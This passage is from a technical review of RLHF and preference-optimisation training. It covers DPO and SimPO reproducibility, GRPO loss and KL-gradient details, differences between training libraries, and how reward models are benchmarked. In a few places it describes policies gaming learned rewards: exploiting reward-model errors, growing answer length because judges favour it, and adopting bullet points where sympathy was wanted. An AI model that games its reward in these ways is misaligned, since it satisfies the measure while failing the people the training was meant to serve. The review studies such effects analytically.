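| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not reported |

Li's headline result, that SimPO goes from worst to best as models grow, depends on how answers are scored. The main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Flexible scoring, which Li reports in an appendix and the last column shows, also finds answers in other formats. Under it, SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods at 7B and DPO comes first. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

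Formatting also explains the dip at 3B. The 3B starting model gets 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Training lowered the flexible score to 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Because all of these scores are far below the starting model's, ranking the methods by them gives little guidance on which one to use.

SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is about 2 points, or 26 problems, and comes from effectively one run of each method. Li listed two seeds per method, but a bug made their results identical.

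Li also trained the 7B models differently, using LoRA, which saves memory by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. To check whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li tried it at 3B and found almost no difference from full training. But two of the three LoRA models, those trained with supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, got exactly as many problems right as their fully trained counterparts had in Li's original runs. That is surprising for such different procedures, so the check is worth repeating before relying on it.

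### Seeds that changed nothing

The bug involved PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and the oxRL framework didn't pass another value. Since training started from a pretrained model and had no other source of randomness, runs labelled with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

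After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The order of the five methods stayed the same, which is some reassurance about the ranking at that size. Li reports no corrected runs at 7B.

The 100-run comparison has an unresolved problem too. Li writes that 12 of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, apparently because of the sampler. Yet the results show a spread in accuracy for every version, and Li does not explain how identical training could lead to different scores. If the five runs of each of these 12 versions were identical, their p-values mean very little.

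Li discovered the sampler bug, described it in detail and released the code and raw outputs, so others can check the work. However, the study has a single author, and a second person might have caught these inconsistencies. It also covers only one model family and one training dataset. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54, with SimPO second. On three general benchmarks, no method moved the average by more than 0.3 points at 1.5B or 0.6 points at 7B. The study therefore mostly measures how well each loss teaches a model to solve GSM8K problems.

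### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, avoided unsuitable defaults by tuning each of 17 algorithms. They asked the methods' inventors which settings to tune, then tried three values for each of three settings, giving every algorithm the same computing budget. They trained more than 3,500 models at Google, all with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

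DPO finished in the top group, together with IPO, GRPO, the classic algorithm REINFORCE and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers. Newer relatives of DPO such as KTO, EXO and GPO did not. Spangher and colleagues used different tasks and a different model from Li, and they tuned the methods, but their result agrees with Li's main conclusion. However, their 17 methods did not include SimPO or ORPO, and they tested an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences as it trains. Li tested the usual version, which learns from a fixed dataset.

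The order within the top group is uncertain. A 7B model that was right about 70% of the time judged 200 answers from each algorithm against the starting model's. If its errors are random, a method that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so that 4-point lead would be hard to distinguish from a tie. DPO's best learning rate was also the lowest one tested in all three experiments, so a lower one might have improved its results.

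### Reproducing SimPO's scores

Reproducing SimPO's results requires matching more than the loss. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) tried to reproduce them with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. The released SimPO model scored 43.4 on AlpacaEval 2 in the paper's evaluation, close to the published 44.7, but the version trained for the paper scored only 31.3.

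The retraining experiment used the public UltraFeedback dataset as it is, while Meng and colleagues kept its prompts and generated new answers with the model they were about to train. DPO scored 23.2 in the retraining experiment and 40.3 in the SimPO paper. SimPO beat DPO in both setups, but both methods did far better in the SimPO paper's. Other settings also differed, so the new answers may not account for the whole difference.

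The same study trained a 13B model based on Llama 2 with almost the same settings for every method. On this model, SimPO scored much lower than DPO, with 7.8 against 15.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.6% against 43.4% on GSM8K, so the result for one model was a poor predictor of the result for the other.

SimPO's developers have published advice on reproducing their scores. They call the learning rate the most important setting and warn that 0.00001, about ten times their highest value, can make a model incoherent or endlessly repetitive. They also describe a problem with chat templates, which put a conversation into the format a model expects. Their released Llama 3 models use the original Llama 3 tokenizer. With the updated version, the generation library vLLM sometimes adds a second beginning-of-text marker, which can change the scores, so they advise checking that each prompt has only one.

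Reproducing SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 results requires version 0.6.2 of the evaluation package because later changes affect the scores, according to SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a summary of the project's code page. The training instructions also specify a PyTorch version. Meng and colleagues suspect that mismatched chat templates contributed to lower maths scores in their tests.

### The case for the variants

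The SimPO paper claims an advantage over DPO in open-ended chat. Li didn't test open-ended chat, so Li's result at 1.5B doesn't rule out that advantage. On GSM8K, the SimPO paper's own results show SimPO scoring slightly higher than DPO for two models and 5 to 7 points lower for the other two.

The evidence that ORPO beats DPO at maths is stronger than ORPO's failed significance test suggests. Meng and colleagues found that it beat DPO on GSM8K by 11 to 20 points for three of their four models and lost by 3.5 for the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which follows their setup, also found that ORPO had the highest average of the methods it compared on the two base models, and highlights its maths results. A plausible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of a correct solution as long as the wrong one's falls further, whereas ORPO's fine-tuning term keeps raising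 the correct one's. Together with Li's 4.1-point difference, this makes it fairly likely that ORPO beats DPO at school maths for some models.

This advantage doesn't hold on every task. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored below DPO for all four models. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO for writing product reviews, found no consistent gain and went back to DPO.

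Tuning improves SimPO but doesn't always bring it level with DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested SimPO with four pairs of β and γ, all with a β of at least 1, and four learning rates. On the same data and starting model, SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, while DPO averaged 63.4. SimPO was also 7.7 points behind on AlpacaEval 2, where it had originally beaten DPO. Papers on new variants still report gains. *ξ-DPO* (2026), for example, reports consistently better results than the best carefully tuned SimPO.

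For *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, which keeps DPO's reference policy but, like SimPO, divides log-probabilities by response length. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall, and the institute adopted it for its released models.

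## Do today's language-model training libraries compute the same thing under the same name?

Much of the evidence comes from training on checkable answers, where a short program, rather than a reward model, compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. But the trainers in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF accept rewards from either source, and most of the differences between them are in what they do with the reward. A discrepancy found with maths problems therefore also affects people who optimise a learned reward model, though perhaps to a different degree.

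Most of the studies use GRPO, which needs no value network because it samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

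### Averaging the loss

The code then has to combine the losses of all the tokens into one number. Suppose a group has two responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 1,000:

| Rule | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response | Long response's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 50% |
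| Average over all tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% |

The original GRPO formula follows the first rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this biases the policy. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, training penalizes each token of the longer one only a tenth as much, so wrong answers tend to grow. Among right answers, shorter ones get larger updates per token. This bias could explain part of the growth in response length during training, which many researchers had read as a sign of developing reasoning.

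The argument for the first rule is that it counts every response equally, while under the second, one long failed response can outweigh several short successes. If the aim is to maximise the average reward per response, however, Liu, Chen and colleagues have the stronger mathematical argument, because the standard policy gradient adds up the terms for all tokens without dividing by length. Averaging over all tokens comes closer to this, although its divisor still changes from batch to batch. An unbiased gradient may not produce the best model after a limited number of noisy steps, so the rules should also be compared experimentally.

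Liu, Chen and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. When one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the advantages, whereas it only doubles them when four are right. The division could do more harm with a learned reward model, because a group whose scores all lie between 2.00 and 2.02 gets advantages about as large as one whose scores run from −3 to 3, even if the small differences are noise.

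The same length bias appears in open-source implementations of PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked popular ones, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all of them divided by response length, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it makes no difference because every sequence has the same length.

Their reported gain is mainly in efficiency, because Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance with shorter wrong answers. They also report 43.3% on the 2024 AIME (13 of 30 problems) for a 7B model, but that figure comes from a whole recipe with its own training problems and prompt template. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, credit the loss averaging alone with leads of 7.3 and 15.7 points over two earlier models. The evidence doesn't support that, because Dr. GRPO also changes the advantages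 and the template alone has a very large effect. Before any reinforcement learning, the same 7B model averaged 0.0%, 26.5% or 38.2% on five maths benchmarks, depending on the template.

### Controlled tests of the averaging rule

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules within one library, Alibaba's ROLL. They trained 8B Qwen3 models on maths problems of varying difficulty and tested them on six benchmarks. Averaging over all tokens worked better for the base model, which had only been pretrained, but averaging within responses worked better on most datasets for the aligned model, which had already had further training.

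The result for the aligned models is less certain. Training improved their accuracy by only about 2% in the baseline runs, which leaves little room for one rule to beat another. The shaded bands in the plots show how much accuracy fluctuated during a run, not how much it varied between seeds.

The same study also tested dividing by the standard deviation. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it destabilised training. On hard problems, removing the division made little difference. These results fit the argument for Dr. GRPO, but also suggest the benefit depends on the data. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO when training agents that search for information.

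"Token-level" averaging can mean two things. If one prompt's responses have 1,000 tokens in total and another's have 10,000, averaging over the whole batch gives the second prompt 91% of the weight. Averaging within each prompt's group first gives each prompt half. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared both versions with averaging within each response first. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy it would eventually reach, and averaging by prompt had the highest estimate. However, they concluded overall that loss averaging mainly affects how quickly a model approaches its eventual accuracy. They also found similar performance whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, the batch's or neither.

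These experiments don't establish one best rule, so a paper has to specify which one it used, and the name GRPO isn't specific enough. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses it for a loss that averages over all the tokens in a group. TRL's settings for GRPO include `grpo`, `dr_grpo`, `dapo` and `bnpo`, and a separate option determines whether the code computes probability ratios per token or per response. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) reports that TRL made token-level averaging its default in August 2025, so "GRPO in TRL with default settings" refers to different losses before and after that change.

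### Where the KL penalty goes

In OpenAI's 2019 code, the KL penalty is part of each token's reward, so some of the divergence that a token causes later in the response also counts against it. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the penalty to the loss, which the software differentiates automatically, so each token's penalty adjusts only that token's probability. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this gives at best part of the KL gradient for the whole response.

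The choice of estimator causes a further problem. Calculating the divergence exactly requires the probability of every possible token, so most code estimates it from the sampled token alone. Let ρ = π_ref/π, the probability of the sampled token under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The plain estimate is −ln ρ. GRPO uses ρ − 1 − ln ρ, which has the same average but usually varies less.

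For example, suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.51. The plain estimate is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second, while GRPO's estimates are 0.21 and 0.81. Both estimates average 0.51, but GRPO's is never negative.

A good estimate of the penalty can still have the wrong gradient. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the policy alters both the value for each sample and how often that sample occurs. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and therefore misses the second effect. The derivation takes four steps:

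1. For a fixed sample, ∇ρ = −ρ ∇ln π and ∇(−ln ρ) = ∇ln π. The gradient of ρ − 1 − ln ρ is therefore (1 − ρ) ∇ln π.
2. Averaged over the policy's samples, ∇ln π is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. That leaves the average of −ρ ∇ln π.
3. Since πρ = π_ref, this average equals −Σ π_ref ∇ln π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).
4. The intended penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), whose gradient is the average of −ln ρ · ∇ln π.

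The code thus penalises the divergence in the opposite direction. (The literature doesn't agree on what to call it. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence, while *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls it the "forward" one.) The next table shows how strongly each version pushes down the probability of a sampled token; a negative number means that it pushes the probability up:

| Token's probability compared with the reference | ρ | Intended push, −ln ρ | Actual push, 1 − ρ |
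|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 times as high | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One tenth as high | 10 | −2.30 | −9 |

The two nearly agree for small changes, but the actual push never exceeds 1, no matter how much the policy has raised a token's probability. This is a serious weakness when the reward model is learned, because text that exploits the model's errors is often text that the reference policy would almost never have written. In the last row, the actual push is about four times too strong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes with this estimator in diffusion models, which generate text by a different process.

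The two penalties also lead to different final policies. For example, there might be two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, that the reference policy is equally likely to produce. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time under the intended penalty and 71% under the other. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the figures are 99.995% and 95%.

Tang and Munos found much the same pattern in language models. When they trained an 8B Llama model on maths problems, both versions of the gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence, because the policy stayed close to the reference. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model, so the policy started far from the reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while GRPO's version made little progress.

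### Which estimators and libraries are affected?

Whether an estimator works depends on where the code puts it. In the reward, its value multiplies ∇ln π; in the loss, the software differentiates it. For single tokens sampled from the current policy, the results are:

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln ρ | correct | correct | zero |
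| ½(ln ρ)² | biased | wrong | correct |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | correct | wrong | that of KL(π_ref‖π) |

Moving the plain estimate from the reward into the loss therefore removes the penalty and leaves only noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also points out that GRPO's estimator gives biased gradients in both the reward and the loss.

The errors from using ρ − 1 − ln ρ in the reward and in the loss cancel when the two are combined. It contributes ρ − 1 − ln ρ in the reward and 1 − ρ in the loss, which add up to the correct −ln ρ. Code can get both terms at once by multiplying the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the token's probability when the policy generated it. This ratio starts at 1, but its gradient supplies the missing term.

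Tang and Munos named TRL and the Allen Institute's Open Instruct as libraries that the problem might affect. Several libraries have since changed their code:

- **TRL** sets the KL penalty to zero by default in GRPO. If a user turns it on, the library applies a correction of this kind, which DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model.
- **NeMo-RL**, from NVIDIA, first got a correction in June 2025, but its developer withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the correct gradient standard for every run with a KL penalty.
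- **verl** has an option that reports the value of ρ − 1 − ln ρ but uses the gradient of ½(ln ρ)², according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

Pan inspected the code of seven libraries as it stood in September and October 2026, and documents the changes to TRL and NeMo-RL. NeMo-RL's early experiments agree with Tang and Munos's finding that the error hardly matters while the policy stays close to the reference.

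For reward learning, TRL's default KL coefficient of zero may matter more than the estimator. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that researchers who check answers with a program can drop the KL penalty and save memory, because the program stays accurate however far the policy moves. A learned reward model loses accuracy if the policy moves too far, yet TRL's GRPO trainer applies no KL penalty by default, whereas its PPO trainer does.

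### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Most of these libraries run the same model in two programs. An engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses, and a training framework computes the gradients. The two programs do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, often in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

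The differences add up over a long response. If the log-probability of each token is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total over 1,000 tokens is typically off by about 0.3, which changes the probability of the whole response by more than a third. PPO and GRPO assume that the responses came from the policy in training. Many trainers recalculate the probabilities with the training framework before updating, so PPO's ratio starts at exactly 1. This hides the mismatch, but the responses still came from a slightly different policy.

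Developers have tried to make the two engines agree more closely. Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for the model's output layer in both engines, because an earlier team had found the largest mismatches there. The estimated performance ceiling on held-out maths problems rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That is a large effect for a change that leaves the algorithm untouched, though both numbers are extrapolated from fitted curves. In models that send each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can also change which experts are used. Rollout routing replay fixes this by making the training framework use the same experts as the generator.

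Other fixes leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training framework to its probability in the generator, up to a cap. If the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the update is multiplied by 1.5. Masked importance sampling ignores tokens whose ratio lies outside set limits. Ring-1T's developers tried truncation but adopted masking for their trillion-parameter model.

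By October 2026, six of the seven libraries in Pan's study offered truncation, six offered masking and five offered routing replay. TRL turns truncation on by default when vLLM generates the responses, so whether a GRPO run in TRL corrects for the mismatch can depend on which generator the user chooses.

Users run into this problem. Pan found 48 public reports of training failures posted on the libraries' discussion pages since January 2025. Twenty-five named a cause or a symptom more specific than collapse, and 12 of those named the mismatch.

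Better arithmetic can't fix some mismatches between training and generation. Masters and colleagues describe a case in verl where the training side inserted an empty pair of thinking tags, absent during generation, into the model's turns. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the record of model-written tokens by tens of positions, so some updates applied to the wrong tokens. Six users reproduced the problem. The version of the generation engine can matter too. An OpenRLHF user reported different reward curves with vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 on the same seed.

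### Different defaults and failed reward calls

*Rollout Cards*, a paper mainly about how researchers score AI agents, also lists differences in training code. Masters and colleagues found that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF had different defaults for three choices that DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, had made prominent. The first is how to average the loss. The second is whether to discard groups in which every response has the same reward and therefore zero advantage. The third is whether to raise the upper clipping limit on probability ratios, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

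According to Pan, all seven libraries had an option for the higher limit by October 2026, but they gave it different names. It is `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF. The best value depends on the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a higher limit helped aligned models but had little effect on base models or made them worse. The 4B aligned model did best at 1.32, the highest limit they tried, and the 8B model did best at 1.28.

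The libraries also differ in what they do when a reward call fails, for instance because a server takes too long to respond. Masters and colleagues read the code at fixed versions, none later than May 2026:

| Code | What happens |
|---|---|
| Verifiers, from Prime Intellect | an error in the reward function becomes a reward of 0 |
| verl's PRIME reward manager | a timeout becomes a reward of 0 |
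| TRL's GRPO trainer | a reward function that returns nothing counts as missing |
| OpenRLHF | an error from a remote reward model leaves the reward empty |

Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the scoring call fails for one of those four. If the code records a zero, the group's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Before any division by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage is −0.375 instead of +0.5, so training makes the answer less likely even though it is correct. The other seven advantages shift too. If the code left the response out, that response would have no effect on the policy.

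TRL may produce the same result, though its approach sounds safer. The code that Masters and colleagues inspected adds up the outputs of all the reward functions and skips any that are missing. If the only reward function returns nothing, the sum is zero.

With a learned reward model, the effect of recording a failed call as zero depends on the scale of the other scores, as did the effect of the fixed −1 in OpenAI's 2019 code. If most scores are well below zero, the failed call gets the highest reward in the group, and training reinforces the response regardless of its content.

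### A ranking that survived three codebases

Some conclusions hold even when the library changes. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every token. The teacher gives feedback on each token, whereas GRPO uses one reward for the whole answer, so one might expect distillation to need less computing.

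With separately trained teachers, it generally needed more. The researchers ran the comparison on three codebases:

| Codebase | Student | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| verl 0.7.0.dev | Qwen3 1.7B, base | their own code, using the student's 16 likeliest tokens |
| verl 0.8.0.dev | Qwen3 1.7B, base | verl's built-in version, using only the sampled token |
| Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3.5 9B, base, after fine-tuning | Tinker's |

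In both versions of verl, GRPO was more accurate than distillation from 4B, 8B and 32B teachers at every compute level measured. In Tinker, after 40 training steps, GRPO got 54.2% of its attempts right on the 2024 AIME and distillation got 1.3%. Each method had eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, so these scores represent about 130 and 3 correct attempts out of 240.

Distillation failed mainly because the student stopped finishing its answers. In Tinker, 98.75% of its responses hit the 16,384-token limit, compared with 26.3% for GRPO. The same thing happened in verl, where many of the student's responses got stuck in loops. A failure this severe is much easier to reproduce than a difference of two or three points between loss functions. A change of averaging rule or numerical precision could hide a difference that small.

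The two verl tests share much of their code, so the Tinker test is a more independent check. The ranking carried over to Tinker, but the numbers can't be compared because that test also used a different student, teacher and set of training problems. The study's "GRPO" differs from the original. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the settings listed for the verl runs include token-level averaging and an upper clipping limit of 1.28.

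The ranking also has limits unrelated to the library. When Liu, Li and colleagues generated one response per prompt for distillation instead of eight, distillation beat GRPO on maths for the same amount of computing, but not on code or a mixture of subjects. When the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO, distillation reached the teacher's accuracy in maths with a fiftieth of the computing that GRPO had needed, not counting the computing used to train the teacher.

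## How much of a reported gain depends on the code that does the scoring?

Two teams with identical policies can report different results, because a score also depends on the test and on the program that runs it. Reward learning papers usually have two things to score, the reward model and the policy trained with it. A higher-scoring reward model often doesn't produce a better policy.

### How RewardBench 2 scores a reward model

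The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder by pairing each prompt with one good response and three bad ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the good response highest, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For the last kind, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

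The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, although the domains contain between 102 and 495 prompts. A prompt with several right answers therefore counts almost five times as much as a prompt about staying on topic. This weighting can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scores 79.5, ahead of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini would score about 80.4 and the Skywork model about 84.4.

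The number of bad responses matters even more. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but compares the good response with one bad response at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 90.1. If its errors were independent, a judge with that accuracy would prefer the good response to all three bad ones about 73% of the time (0.901³). Errors tend to cluster on hard prompts, which raises that figure, so 79.5 is roughly what one would expect. A score of 85 would have topped the list that Malik and colleagues published but would be near the bottom of the one in *R-Align*.

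When the judge is a language model, the code also has to turn its output into a number. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) had a large Qwen model rate responses from 1 to 5 and compared two ways of reading the rating. The first takes the most likely digit, and the second averages all five digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4 for one response, and 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4 for another, the first method scores both as 5, while the second scores them 4.6 and 4.9. On RewardBench 2, the same judge scored 69.8 with the first method and 74.4 with the second.

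### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

Malik and colleagues tested this with 17 reward models. They used each one to train the same starting model, the Allen Institute's supervised fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B, with PPO in the Open Instruct library. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, without further training. The next table shows the average results on standard benchmarks. The two right-hand columns use different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared.

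| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

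Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Training with any of the nine matching reward models raised the score to about 60, even though their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, the second lowest of the nine. Benchmark score had a correlation of about −0.26 with the PPO result, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs, and about 0.72 with the best-of-16 result. In a larger test of 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark and best-of-16 performance.

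The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished responses, but they were worse training signals than any of the nine matching models. The one with the highest score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training alone was apparently enough to make the reward models less effective for training. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

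Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might contribute to the problem. But the Llama-based reward models did very well at choosing among the Tulu policy's initial responses, so the trouble probably starts later, when PPO has moved the policy towards text on which they are less accurate. All 17 runs also started from the same Tulu policy, so the results can't rule out that Llama-based reward models are poor training signals for any policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model could test this.

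Small differences between the PPO results mean little. Two of the nine matching reward models have identical listed settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap equal to two-thirds of the range across all nine. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several PPO configurations, which tends to make good reward models look alike and would hide a policy that improved and then collapsed.

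Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On three benchmarks, the models' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers then used each model to train the same 8B policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

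Lai and colleagues blame the reward models' reasoning. Among RRM-32B's correct choices on the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but does so because the sympathetic one has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to use bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched, and because the two reward models differ in many other ways.

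*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a similar case in which the reward model labels data for preference training instead of scoring responses during PPO. Fine-tuning on labels from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, produced significantly worse models than fine-tuning on the Qwen judge's labels. The comparison comes from early experiments, and the paper gives no figures for it.

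A paper that reports only a higher benchmark score therefore shows that its reward model is better at ranking finished responses. The score is good evidence for using the model to pick the best of several responses, but weak evidence for using it in PPO. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2's correlations with four other accuracy measures were between 0.89 and 0.97, and none of these measures predicted the poor PPO results of the Llama-based models. A very low score is still informative, since the three reward models trained on reversed preferences also produced three of the worst policies.

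Researchers are looking for measures that predict training results better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some errors don't hurt a policy in training and a few help it. It proposes a measure that gives more weight to the harmful errors. Across several datasets and model families, this measure usually correlated better than accuracy with the trained model's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more closely with PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. That result comes from the benchmark's own developers and concerns a narrower task.

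### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Even reward models from the same code and data can disagree. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They turned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time, compared with 94% for random choices. The disagreement grew during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty.

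*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) also finds that accuracy is fairly stable across seeds. Its three standard Bradley–Terry reward models had accuracies of 74.3%, 74.6% and 74.9%. The average gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair varied more, by 8%. If β is fixed, larger gaps make the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward, so two PPO runs with the same settings can effectively have different penalties.

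In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the standard deviation over five seeds was 1.1 points for the overall RewardBench 2 score and 7.2 points for questions with several right answers. Across five runs with the same seed, these fell to 0.4 and 0.8, so most of the variation came from the seed, not the hardware. If two methods are equally good and a team trains each once, the difference between their overall scores has a standard deviation of about 1.1 × √2 ≈ 1.6 points. A two-point lead from single runs on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

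Disagreement in the raw scores is harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model and found an average variance of more than 4 in the scores they gave to the same response. But training on comparisons doesn't determine a reward's zero point, so two networks can give very different scores and still rank the responses in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

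### Answer length

Policies often learn to write longer answers during RLHF, and judges often prefer them, so part of a higher win rate may reflect length alone. An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found that longer outputs accounted for much of RLHF's measured gain. Even a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

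In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, PPO still beat plain fine-tuning among summaries of similar length, so length doesn't explain all of the gain. Whether training makes summaries longer or shorter also depends on the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues got summaries that were too long when they trained for overall quality and too short when they trained for factual accuracy. Combining several reward models didn't remove these biases, because the models shared them. For example, every reward model in the group gave a good score to one wordy reply that failed to answer the question.

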